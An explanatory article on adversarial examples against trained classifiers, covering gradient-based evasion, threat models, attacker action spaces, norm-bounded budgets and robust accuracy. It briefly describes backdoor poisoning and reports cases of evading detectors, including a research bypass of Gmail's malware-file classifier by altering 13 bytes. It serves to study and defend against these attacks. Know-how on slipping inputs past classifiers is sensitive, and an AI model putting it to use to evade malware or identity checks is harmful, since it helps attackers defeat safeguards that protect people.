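# Adversarial examples at test time: norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks

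## How an input can mislead a trained classifier

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In a typical case, from the lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), an image classifier labels a photograph of a pig "airliner" after somebody adds noise too faint for people to notice. Researchers have built such inputs against spam filters, malware detectors and voice assistants, but most of the published work concerns images. Most of the image work studies norm-bounded attacks, in which the attacker can make only small changes to the pixels, within a limit set by a mathematical norm (a measure of size). Unrestricted attacks have no size limit and require only that people can still label the picture correctly.

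### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of brightness levels, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. Dividing each level by 255 scales it to between 0 and 1, and reading the grid row by row gives a vector $x$, an ordered list of numbers. The handwritten digits in MNIST, a dataset common in this literature, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 numbers. Colour images need three numbers per pixel, so a 224 by 224 photograph is a list of 150,528 numbers. Each image is a point in a space with as many dimensions as its list has numbers. Nearly all points in this space look like static, but the classifier gives an output for every one of them.

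A classifier is a function from these points to labels. It computes one score per class, $f_1(x), \dots, f_k(x)$, and outputs the class with the highest score. Neural networks compute these scores through many layers of simple arithmetic and usually convert them into probabilities, such as 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. The classifier thus divides the space of images into regions with one label each. The decision boundary is the border between regions, where the two highest scores tie. With only two classes, a single score $g(x)$ is enough. For example, a score above zero could mean malicious and a score below zero legitimate, with the boundary where $g(x) = 0$. An attacker wants a point on the wrong side of the boundary, such as an image that still shows a pig but lies in the airliner region.

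### Turning the gradient on the input

The usual way to find such a point adapts the method used to train the classifier. Training uses a loss, a number that is small when the classifier gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. If the right label is "airplane" and the classifier gives it 99.9%, the loss is about 0.001; at 0.1% the loss is about 6.9. The classifier's behaviour depends on its weights, adjustable numbers written $\theta$. Training repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, a list of slopes, one for each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, using many images.

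An attacker leaves the weights alone and moves the image. Mądry and colleagues set the two problems next to each other. Training solves

$$\min_{\theta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x, y)$$

where $y$ is the right label. The attack solves

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation, the difference between the attacked image and the original, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. The gradient that matters here is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. It has one entry per pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which the loss rises as that value goes up. Backpropagation, the algorithm that supplies the gradients for training, supplies this one just as cheaply. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) describes the procedure in plain words: take a picture of an airplane, find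 the direction in picture space that makes "cat" more probable, and give the picture a little push that way.

Linear classifiers give the simplest explanation of why a small perturbation can be enough to mislead a classifier. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w^\top x$. Adding a perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w^\top \delta$. If an attacker may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$, the score increases most when they raise every value with a positive weight by $\varepsilon$ and lower every value with a negative weight by $\varepsilon$. The score then rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ values with average absolute weight $m$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that this total grows with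 $n$ while the change to any one pixel does not. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $m = 0.1$, the score of an MNIST digit changes by about 4, and the score of a 224×224 colour photograph by about 750.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a linear model (logistic regression) that tells 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary digits, but 99% after a perturbation of 0.25 per pixel, which leaves the digits legible. They argue that deep networks are vulnerable for much the same reason, since designers make them behave nearly linearly so that they train easily. This explanation remains a hypothesis, but the attack doesn't depend on it, because the gradient shows how to change the input whether or not the network is close to linear.

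Random noise does far less damage than designed perturbations because its effects on the classifier's output mostly cancel out. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two on MNIST in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but 51% of them were still classified correctly. Designed perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of a change therefore matters much more than its size, and poor image quality does not explain adversarial examples.

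### Attacks at test time and attacks on training data

These errors can occur even when training works as intended. Mądry and colleagues observe that ordinary training minimises the average loss over examples from some distribution, without accounting for an opponent. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, explains the problem through the standard assumption that training and test examples are independent draws from one distribution. An attacker picks unusual inputs, so they come from a different distribution. The inputs need not be independent either, because an attacker who finds a single mistake can send the same input again every time. A classifier with 99% test accuracy can therefore still fail on every input that an attacker submits.

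In a test-time attack, which security researchers also call evasion, the attacker changes only the input to a model that has finished training. Attackers who can reach the training data can instead carry out a poisoning attack, altering training examples so that the model learns the wrong thing. A backdoor attack is a kind of poisoning that teaches the model to respond to a trigger, such as a mark on a stop sign that makes the model output "speed limit". The attacker eventually shows the trained model a special input, as in a test-time attack, but that input exploits a weakness the attacker planted rather than one left by ordinary training. Other attackers send a finished model ordinary-looking queries to copy it or extract private training data, rather than to cause errors.

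*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, makes the same division. It classifies attacks by when they happen in the model's life cycle, and lists evasion separately from the several kinds of poisoning.

### From spam to ostriches

Test-time attacks are older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, dates its beginning to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, studied spam filters. These filters were linear, meaning that they gave each word a weight and classified a message by the total. A spammer could get a message through, and keep it readable, by misspelling a few heavily weighted "bad" words or adding some "good" ones. The calculation is the same as for the linear image classifier, with words in place of pixels. Around 2005, real spammers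 began putting their text inside images, and once filters could extract the text, the spammers covered the images with random noise patterns.

For a while some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files and got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. Biggio and Roli think the attack was at fault, since its design suited linear classifiers, and surviving an attack meant for a different target is weak evidence of security. (The same mistake comes up again and again in later work on defences.)

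In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first version 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues used the gradient to build the better attack. They started from a malicious input and moved it step by step in the direction that lowered the detector's score $g(x)$, up to a maximum distance from the start. They continued past the decision boundary towards the lowest score within reach, because a defender could catch an input just past the boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

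Biggio and colleagues' main test used 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, each described by how often certain keywords occur in it. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, so they allowed the attacker only to add keywords. Against a linear support vector machine, a standard two-class method, 5 to 10 additions were nearly always enough to evade detection. An attacker who didn't have the detector and trained an imitation on 100 sample files did only slightly worse. Neural networks looked much safer at first because their score was almost flat far from the boundary, which left the gradient too small to guide the attack. They then added a term that pulled the file towards known harmless ones, which let the attack make progress again.

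They also altered a handwritten 3 so that a classifier labelled it 7. The altered digit looked only faintly like a 7 without the extra term, but adding the term produced a blend of 3 and 7, for which the correct label may no longer be "3". The same doubt applies to any attack that makes large changes.

Szegedy and colleagues came to the subject differently, according to Biggio and Roli. They were trying to interpret what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would change its label. The changes they found were almost invisible, though they had expected the background or the shape of the object to alter. For every image they tried, on every network they studied, they found a near-identical image that the network got wrong. In one set of pictures, the network labelled all the altered images "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on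 a scale from 0 to 1, less than two brightness levels out of 255. Many of the altered images also misled networks with a different design or different training data. The paper introduced the name "adversarial examples", which Goodfellow, a co-author, says he coined.

### What the term covers

Szegedy and colleagues used the term "adversarial example" for an imperceptibly small perturbation of an image that the model had classified correctly, and many researchers still use it in this narrow sense. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as the result of a small, well-crafted perturbation of a natural input. *Evolutionary Adversarial Dataset Generation Uncovers Issues in XGBoost* (Lopez-Rincon, Kononova and Tonda, 2026) likewise describes the field as a search for samples that a model mispredicts and that stay as close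 as possible to the training data.

The broad meaning comes from OpenAI's 2017 post, and Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. On this definition, an adversarial example is any input that somebody has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". Gilmer and colleagues say the input matters because an adversary supplied it, not because of any special property it has. They want the wider term to cover cases such as image spam, where the spammer composes the whole picture from scratch and there is no original for it to be close to.

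Goodfellow now prefers the broad definition to his own earlier usage. Under it, he counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph is an adversarial example because he was looking for a strange setting that would defeat the model, even though nobody perturbed anything. He also measures error against the truth rather than human perception, because people mislabel things too. Their labels are only the best approximation available for pictures of objects. Finally, he includes inputs that an attacker intended to cause a mistake but that failed to do so. If these were excluded, the error rate on adversarial examples would be 100% by definition, and nobody could use it to compare models.

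Under the broad definition, the same apple photograph is an adversarial example if an attacker sends it and an ordinary error if a customer does, so nobody can identify an adversarial example from the image alone. The definition still seems right for security, since the damage is the same either way and the attacker can repeat it at will.

Researchers still focus on small perturbations partly for convenience. To score a classifier on a new image, they need the right label, and human labelling is slow and expensive. If the new image is close enough to a labelled one, they can copy the label across. But an attacker has no reason to care about labelling. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They argue that finding the smallest change that causes an error is a good way to test a model's sensitivity, but a real attacker will make whatever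 changes they can to maximize the model's confidence in its error.

### One photograph, two attacks

In the best-known example in the field, Goodfellow and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so that GoogLeNet, an image classifier from Google, confidently labeled it "gibbon". They computed the network's input gradient and moved every pixel value by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry. The amount was 0.007 on the network's number scale, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, and the altered photograph looks identical to the original.

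Now suppose the attacker recolours the same photograph, turning the white fur orange and the leaves purple, and tries one tint after another until the network's label is wrong. Many pixel values have moved by 70 or 80 brightness levels instead of one. Anybody comparing the two pictures would notice the difference at once, but anybody shown only the recoloured one would still say "panda". It is an adversarial example under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. A proof that changing pixel values by one level cannot alter the network's label would not cover it. A computer can confirm that the noise attack was fair by measuring the distance between the two images, but a person has to look at the recoloured picture and judge what it shows.

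## Threat models: what the attacker wants, knows and may change

A threat model is an explicit set of assumptions about what the attacker wants, what they know about the victim model, whether they act before or after the defender, and what they can change. Whether faint noise or new colours make the better attack on the panda photograph depends on these assumptions. Orange fur may give the attack away if somebody will look at the picture; otherwise, the attacker has no reason to keep the change small. Gilmer and colleagues treat the assumptions as the rules of a game between attacker and defender, and add that the rules should give both sides a chance, so no practical attack or defence should win every time.

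### Which error the attacker wants

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the model output one particular wrong label, such as "dog" for a photograph of a cat. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts as a success. Untargeted attacks are easier, because every successful targeted attack also meets the untargeted goal. With only two labels, as in a detector that sorts files into malicious and harmless, there is no difference.

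Some attackers fall in between. Someone trying to get through a face-recognition door may not care which authorized employee the system mistakes them for.

An attacker usually wants the labelling error only as a means to something else, such as entering a building. Gilmer and colleagues assume for simplicity that the attacker succeeds exactly when the model errs. But they think that if the attacker has an easier way in that doesn't involve the model, research on adversarial examples may be missing what matters for that system's security.

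### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model. In the 2025 edition of their taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues take this to include the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Such an attacker can compute the input gradient directly. Vassilev and colleagues concede that full knowledge is a very strong assumption, and say that researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

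Black-box attackers don't have the weights, but they differ a lot in what they can observe:

- With access to scores, they can change an input slightly and watch the model's confidence rise or fall, which lets them estimate the gradient.
- With access to labels only, they learn which side of the decision boundary an input is on, and nothing about how far away the boundary is.
- With no access, they have to craft the input on a surrogate model and hope that it also misleads the victim model.

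The number of queries an attacker can make also matters. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000, which is practical against an online service but not against a phone that demands a passcode after a few failed attempts. Gray-box attackers fall between white-box and black-box attackers, and might know the model's architecture but not its weights.

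It is hard to say in general how much access to a model an attacker realistically has. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, treat query access as the realistic case for computer vision. But *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that designers of network intrusion detectors don't build them for outsiders to query, so assuming even query access may be too generous to the attacker. On the other hand, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, had full white-box access to a model used in Gmail because Google had published it.

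### Who moves second

If the attacker must commit before the defender does, to a procedure that doesn't depend on the defender's model, then the inputs that procedure produces follow some fixed distribution. The defender can collect a sample of them and train a model to classify them correctly or detect them. If the defender commits first, the attacker can search for inputs that particular model gets wrong, and the defender has no fixed distribution to learn in advance.

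A standard inequality expresses the same point. If $L(d, a)$ is the defender's loss when the defender uses model $d$ and the attacker sends inputs $a$, then

$$\max_{a} \min_{d} L(d, a) \;\le\; \min_{d} \max_{a} L(d, a)$$

On the left, the attacker commits first and the defender picks the best reply; on the right, the order is reversed. The defender never does worse by moving second, and usually does better.

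Gilmer and colleagues complain that many papers don't make clear whether the attacker or the defender moves first. Several groups proposed statistical detectors for adversarial examples, which can work if the attacker has already chosen an attack. Carlini and Wagner then broke many of these detectors by designing attacks against them. It would have helped to say at the outset whether a defence was reactive, meaning that it adapts to attacks already in use, or proactive, meaning that it has to withstand attacks nobody has tried yet. Most work on norm-bounded attacks appears to require a proactive defence.

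Many real contests between attackers and defenders are repeated, so a defence can be useful without being permanent. When spammers were misspelling words to get past filters, Sculley, Wachman and Brodley built a filter that could handle the misspellings. It still made errors in the worst case, but Gilmer and colleagues consider the work sensible because it addressed what spammers were doing at the time.

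*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest in which attackers and defenders respond to each other repeatedly. Defenders publish their models, attackers submit images, and the organisers release the attacks every week. A new defence must withstand all earlier submissions before it can enter, and the first to survive 90 days of new attacks wins half the prize money. NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. The institute presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems, which amounts to treating security as a repeated game.

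### Who picks the starting input

The attacker in the panda example began with a photograph, and its source matters. Gilmer and colleagues distinguish attackers who are given a random draw from the data from those who choose their own starting point. Earlier research on spam made the same distinction between spammers who must get one particular message through and those who are satisfied if any message gets through.

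An attacker who can choose the input has a big advantage, because they can discard difficult inputs and keep easy ones. If a classifier errs on 1% of ordinary images, an attacker who can submit any ordinary image will need about 100 attempts on average to find an error, without altering any pixels. Gilmer and colleagues found people on Twitter doing roughly this to "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a picture contains a hot dog. The pictures that fooled it included a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, and finding them seems to have required no knowledge of machine learning.

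Some attacks, such as image spam, have no starting input. A person in a disguise has one, their undisguised face, only in a technical sense, unless the guard saw them before they put the disguise on.

### Five action spaces

Gilmer and colleagues define five action spaces, or sets of moves open to the attacker, based on how the starting input is chosen and what is required of the finished input.

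| Action space | Starting input | Condition on the finished input |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A draw from the data, not the attacker's choice | People cannot detect any change from the original |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A draw from the data, not the attacker's choice | Any change is allowed if the content survives: a picture of a particular person must clearly still show that person |
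| Non-suspicious input | Anything, or none | It looks or sounds to people like a real input |
| Content-constrained input | Anything, or none | It carries a required content or payload: it must show a cat, for instance, but not a particular cat |
| Unconstrained input | Anything, or none | None |

**Indistinguishable perturbation.** Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product that an attacker could sensibly attack only with changes people cannot detect, and found none. A subtle change often helps the attacker, since the attack may go undiscovered for longer. But an attacker who can't make the change subtle will make a more visible one rather than give up. The nearest case they discuss is a licence plate doctored to defeat traffic cameras. The driver has to start from their own plate, and may want it to look much the same in case the police pull them over for something else. But nothing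 limits them to changes that people cannot detect. They could use a retractable cover, fake mud or a clear spray that overexposes the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues expect drivers to prefer such methods, which also stop a human reviewer from reading the plate in the picture.

**Content-preserving perturbation.** A pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid, while an automated system compares streams with the copyrighted original. The pirate can't substitute another match, because the audience wants this one, but can change almost everything else about the video, for example by cropping it, adding a large border or filming it off a television screen. The changes don't need to be invisible, because the viewers want the attack to succeed and won't mind them. Someone who posts compromising pictures of a person to harass them has the same action space, and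 can alter the images freely as long as the victim remains recognisable. In this case, though, the people who see the images are neither helping the attacker nor guarding against the attack.

**Non-suspicious input.** An attacker wants a voice assistant to unlock a house or buy something, and hides the command in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The attacker may change any part of the recording, which need not resemble any particular original but must sound like something people would ignore. This scenario assumes that someone is in the room to hear the recording and that the assistant doesn't announce what it is about to do. In an empty house, the attacker could play any noise, so the input would be unconstrained.

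In the blocklist scenario, a group of people banned from an area want to get any one of them past cameras that search for their faces. They can choose whom to send and how to disguise that person. The guards don't know the banned faces, but they check that everybody's face is visible, so whoever is sent has to look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. Without guards, this condition would not apply. The action space therefore depends on who is watching, and the watcher may also be a machine. Panebianco and colleagues measure stealth towards people and stealth towards automatic detectors separately, and find that existing attacks tend to achieve one property by sacrificing others.

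**Content-constrained input.** A spam email has to deliver an advertisement, but the spammer can change the wording, layout and pictures, or write a completely new email if a draft is blocked. Malware has to perform its harmful function, and how it appears to a person may not matter. Its author can change any of the code as long as that function still works. Some viruses already encrypt their payload and vary the routine that decrypts it, so two copies have little in common.

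**Unconstrained input.** A thief wants to unlock a stolen phone that checks for the owner's face using depth and brightness images. Nobody is watching and there is no message to deliver, so the thief can hold any object in front of the camera. The thief must be able to make the object, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits separately because they can apply in any of the five spaces.

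The spaces are only partly ordered from strict to loose. An indistinguishable change always preserves the content, and an unconstrained attacker can do whatever the others can. But carrying content and avoiding suspicion are separate constraints. Image spam may look suspicious and still carry its advertisement, while the voicemail that opens the door sounds harmless but need not carry any content for people.

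### Where norm-bounded and unrestricted attacks fall

Gilmer and colleagues identify a standard set of rules for norm-bounded attacks in well over fifty papers on defences. Under these rules, the attacker receives a starting input drawn from the data and may add any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $p$ specifies the norm used to measure the perturbation's size. The error may be targeted or untargeted, and the defender usually moves first.

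Indistinguishable perturbation is the action space closest to the norm-bounded rules, but it matches them only loosely. Many papers allow budgets large enough for people to see the change, while shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to notice and usually exceeds the budget. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use robustness guarantees, attributes the popularity of these rules partly to how easily researchers can construct the attacks. Gilmer and colleagues argue that the rules match no real attacker they could find.

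Most unrestricted attacks are content-preserving or content-constrained. The recoloured panda is content-preserving if the attacker had to use that photograph, and content-constrained if any picture of a panda would have done. The contest by Brown and colleagues is clearly content-constrained. An attacker may submit any image that every human judge considers an unambiguous bird or an unambiguous bicycle, and wins if the model confidently gives it the other label. The model may decline to answer, but on no more than 20% of a set of ordinary test images. The other rules favour the attacker, who moves second and gets the trained model and its training code.

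"Unrestricted" therefore does not mean "unconstrained". An unconstrained attacker could legitimately use a square of static that the model labels "bird", but the contest judges would reject it because it shows neither a bird nor a bicycle.

### The same attacks in NIST's terms

Vassilev and colleagues released a draft of the next edition of NIST's taxonomy for comment on 9 November 2026. It arranges attacks by type of machine-learning method, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks on agentic systems, which take actions as well as giving answers, and adds an index for them. It also uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the 2025 edition used "AI".

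The 2025 edition defines the attacker's goal as the kind of security violation: disrupting a service, making the model perform wrongly (an integrity violation), or extracting private information. Making a classifier err at test time is an integrity violation, whether or not the attack is targeted. The edition puts what the attacker can change under a capability called "testing data control". This covers all five action spaces of Gilmer and colleagues, so it doesn't distinguish a pirate who must keep the boxing match watchable from a thief who can show the phone anything. The edition also has no dimension for the order of play or the choice of starting input.

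The glossary defines an adversarial example as a "modified testing sample" that makes a model misbehave. This definition fits the panda image with added noise better than it fits image spam.

### Evasion of systems in use

The clearest cases of evasion by real attackers are a few years old, and the methods were simple. Vassilev and colleagues describe more than 80,000 attempts to fool the identity checks of the company ID.me in the second half of 2020. To claim unemployment benefits, people wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. Apruzzese and colleagues examined 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain, and found 100 adversarial examples among them. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than using gradients. *A No-Defense Defense* cites the same group's observation that there is no concrete evidence of real attackers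 using gradients to evade an intrusion detector.

The best recent evidence comes from researchers rather than criminals. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, attacked the system that scans Gmail attachments for malware. The system first does a quick check against known signatures. A neural network called Magika then identifies the file's type, and the system sends the file to a scanner for that type. If Magika mistakes a PDF for a Windows program, the file goes to a scanner that isn't designed to detect malware in PDFs. The attackers therefore needed only an untargeted error from Magika, which its makers had never presented as resistant to attack.

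They hypothesised that Gmail was running the published version of Magika, which would give them white-box access, and checked that it behaved the same way by sending some files through Gmail, with permission and only to their own accounts. Changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify its type 90% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often malware was delivered, but they also showed, as a proof of concept, that malicious files could pass the entire system.

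Nasr and colleagues counted the changed bytes to measure how hard an attack is and to compare defences, not to set a limit on the attacker. A malicious file with 1,000 altered bytes is still malicious if it runs, and it doesn't have to seem similar to the original to a person. The researchers also think their case is unusual, because gradient attacks are rarely the easiest way to do harm, but here the alternative was to disguise the malware itself, which is laborious.

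The defence changed the threat model by having Gmail keep a small set of secrets about its version of the model, much as a cryptographic system keeps a key. Attackers would then have to rely on queries or a surrogate. Against the version Gmail adopted, a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed just 20% of the time.

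## Norm-bounded perturbations: definition and geometry

Researchers attacking Gmail's file classifier measured an attack by the number of bytes it changed. The equivalent for an image is the number of pixels changed, but most researchers prefer norms that also account for how much each pixel value changes. The images within a norm-bounded attacker's budget of $\varepsilon$ form a norm ball around the original.

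### Four norms

Suppose an image has $n$ values, each between 0 and 1, so that $\delta$ is a list of $n$ changes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \left( \sum_{i=1}^{n} |\delta_i|^p \right)^{1/p}$$

The larger $p$ is, the more the biggest changes dominate the total. Four versions are common:

- $L_0$ is the number of entries of $\delta$ that aren't zero. An attacker with a budget of 10 can repaint ten pixels in any colours but must leave the rest alone. (Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, even if all three of its values change. Strictly speaking, $L_0$ isn't a norm, because doubling a perturbation doesn't double it.)
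- $L_1$ is the sum of the absolute changes, $\sum_i |\delta_i|$. With a budget of 10, an attacker can turn ten black pixels of a grey image white, or change a thousand pixels by 0.01 each.
- $L_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Squaring makes small changes cheap. Changing a hundred pixels by 0.1 each costs 10 in $L_1$ but only 1 in $L_2$, the same as turning one black pixel white.
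- $L_\infty$ is the largest single change, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The attacker can change every value in the image, but none by more than $\varepsilon$.

Most work uses $L_\infty$, and Goodfellow defends the choice with an example from MNIST. He looked for pairs of different digits that lie close together, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The closest pair in $L_0$ was a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 of their 784 pixels, with an $L_1$ distance of 35 and an $L_2$ distance of 4.86. Changing every pixel of the 3 by 0.25 leaves it legible, but the $L_0$ distance is 784, the $L_1$ distance 196 and the $L_2$ distance 7. By all three norms, the noisy 3 is farther from the original than the 7 is. Only $L_\infty$ ranks the noisy 3 as closer, at a distance of 0.25, compared with 1 for the 7. Goodfellow adds that $L_0$ and $L_1$ can do better on other examples. Carlini and Wagner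 don't name a best norm, since no norm matches human perception perfectly.

### The attack problem and robust accuracy

With the norm ball as the set of permitted changes, the attack problem becomes

$$\max_{\delta} \; \text{loss}(\theta, x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \;\; x + \delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps every pixel value between black and white, so the result is still an image. Attackers solve the problem approximately by following gradients or querying the model.

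Robust accuracy is the defender's side of the same problem. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended image classifiers, define it as the fraction of test images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(x_i + \delta) = y_i \;\text{ for all }\; \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon \,\big]$$

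Here $f$ gives the model's label, and the bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute this number exactly for a large network, because the ball contains too many images to check and the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run attacks and report the share of images that the model still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that an image is not robust, but an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, so the reported figure is an upper bound, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Proof methods give lower bounds, which Croce and colleagues say are often far too low.

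*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) computes attack success rate only over images that the model classified correctly before the attack, so the rate is not simply 100% minus robust accuracy. If a model gets 9,000 of 10,000 images right and an attack spoils 3,000 of those, the attack success rate is 33% and the robust accuracy is 60%. A model with low accuracy before the attack can therefore have both a low attack success rate and a low robust accuracy.

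### The usual budgets

RobustBench uses an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 and an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes, the $L_\infty$ budget is 4/255. These $L_\infty$ budgets let an attacker change each pixel value by at most 8 or 4 of the 255 brightness steps, respectively. Croce and colleagues took the budgets from earlier papers, which had chosen them so that perturbations within the budget should not change an image's true label.

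These budgets have become conventions. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples), uses 8/255 on most datasets because all previous work did. For greyscale tissue images, it uses 3/255 to reduce the risk of changing the true label.

People can often see perturbations of 4/255 or 8/255, though they can still recognize what the image shows. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people 50 bird photographs each and asked whether each photograph had been perturbed. Participants nearly always missed perturbations of 1/255, but they caught most of those at 4/255 and over 80% at 8/255. Four fifths of the images were perturbed, which favored guessing "perturbed", but people who guessed that way would have caught the 1/255 perturbations too. Participants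 had also seen examples and knew what to look for, unlike a casual viewer.

Robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the perturbation budget. Redgrave and Czajka trained a small network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, and its accuracy fell from 92% on clean images to 39% at 1/255, 6% at 2/255 and zero at 8/255. With standard adversarial training, the same network reached 74% on clean images, 50% at 4/255 and 28% at 8/255. Defended models also fail when the budget is large enough. *SDM* (2026) reports that a standard attack on one defended CIFAR-10 model succeeded 57% of the time at 8/255 and 99.6% at 24/255.

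### The shape of the ball

An $L_\infty$ ball is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$, and an $L_2$ ball is round. In many dimensions the corners of the cube are a long way out. A CIFAR-10 image has $32 \times 32 \times 3 = 3{,}072$ values, so an attacker who changes every one of them by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an $L_2$ length of

$$\sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 1.74$$

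With pixel values scaled to [0, 1], changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the usual $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 1.74, roughly three and a half times the usual $L_2$ budget of 0.5. But an $L_2$ attacker can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times as far as the $L_\infty$ budget allows. Neither ball contains the other, and a model can be robust in one without being robust in the other. For the same change per value, $L_2$ length also grows with image size. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, changing every value by 4/255 gives an $L_2$ length of about 6.1, although each value moves only half as far as in the CIFAR-10 case.

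An ordinary model makes errors in many directions within the ball. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation that moved each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images across the decision boundary, then for the next shortest at right angles to the first, and so on for dozens of directions. The distance to the boundary grew only slowly from one direction to the next, and it usually stayed small in the directions between them. For the ordinary network, people would start to notice the perturbations only after the fiftieth direction. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it, and the adversarially trained network's perturbations became noticeable at around the twentieth direction.

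### Harmless changes outside the ball

In a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image whose left half is black and right half is white, moving the edge between the halves one pixel to the left changes only one column of 32 pixels, from 0 to 1. A viewer would barely notice the shift. The table compares this with changing every pixel of the same image by 8/255.

| Norm | Edge moved by one pixel | Every pixel changed by 8/255 |
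|---|---|---|
| $L_0$ | 32 | 1,024 |
| $L_1$ | 32 | 32.1 |
| $L_2$ | $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$ | 1.0 |
| $L_\infty$ | 1 | 0.031 |

The shift's $L_\infty$ norm is 32 times the usual budget. Raising the budget to $\varepsilon = 1$ would admit the shift, but an $L_\infty$ ball of that size contains every possible image. $L_2$ is not much better. On an MNIST-sized image with 28 rows, the same shift has an $L_2$ norm of about 5.3, more than the distance of 4.86 between Goodfellow's 3 and 7, so an $L_2$ ball large enough to contain the shift would also contain changes that turn one digit into another.

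Edges in real photographs are softer than this, so a shift usually changes pixel values less, but the problem remains. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares an 8/255 attack with cropping two pixels off an image and resizing it, using LPIPS, a distance based on how a neural network responds to two images. The attack scored 0.067 on average and the crop 0.074, so by this measure they are about equally noticeable. On SSIM, another similarity score, the attack was the milder change. Recolouring goes even further outside the bound, and the orange panda exceeds the ImageNet budget of four brightness levels many times over.

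### Different pictures inside the ball

The ball can also contain images that people would label differently from the original. A model that keeps its original label on such an image is wrong, yet it counts as robust. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) calls these images invariance-based adversarial examples. They reverse the usual attack, which changes the model's label but not the label people would give.

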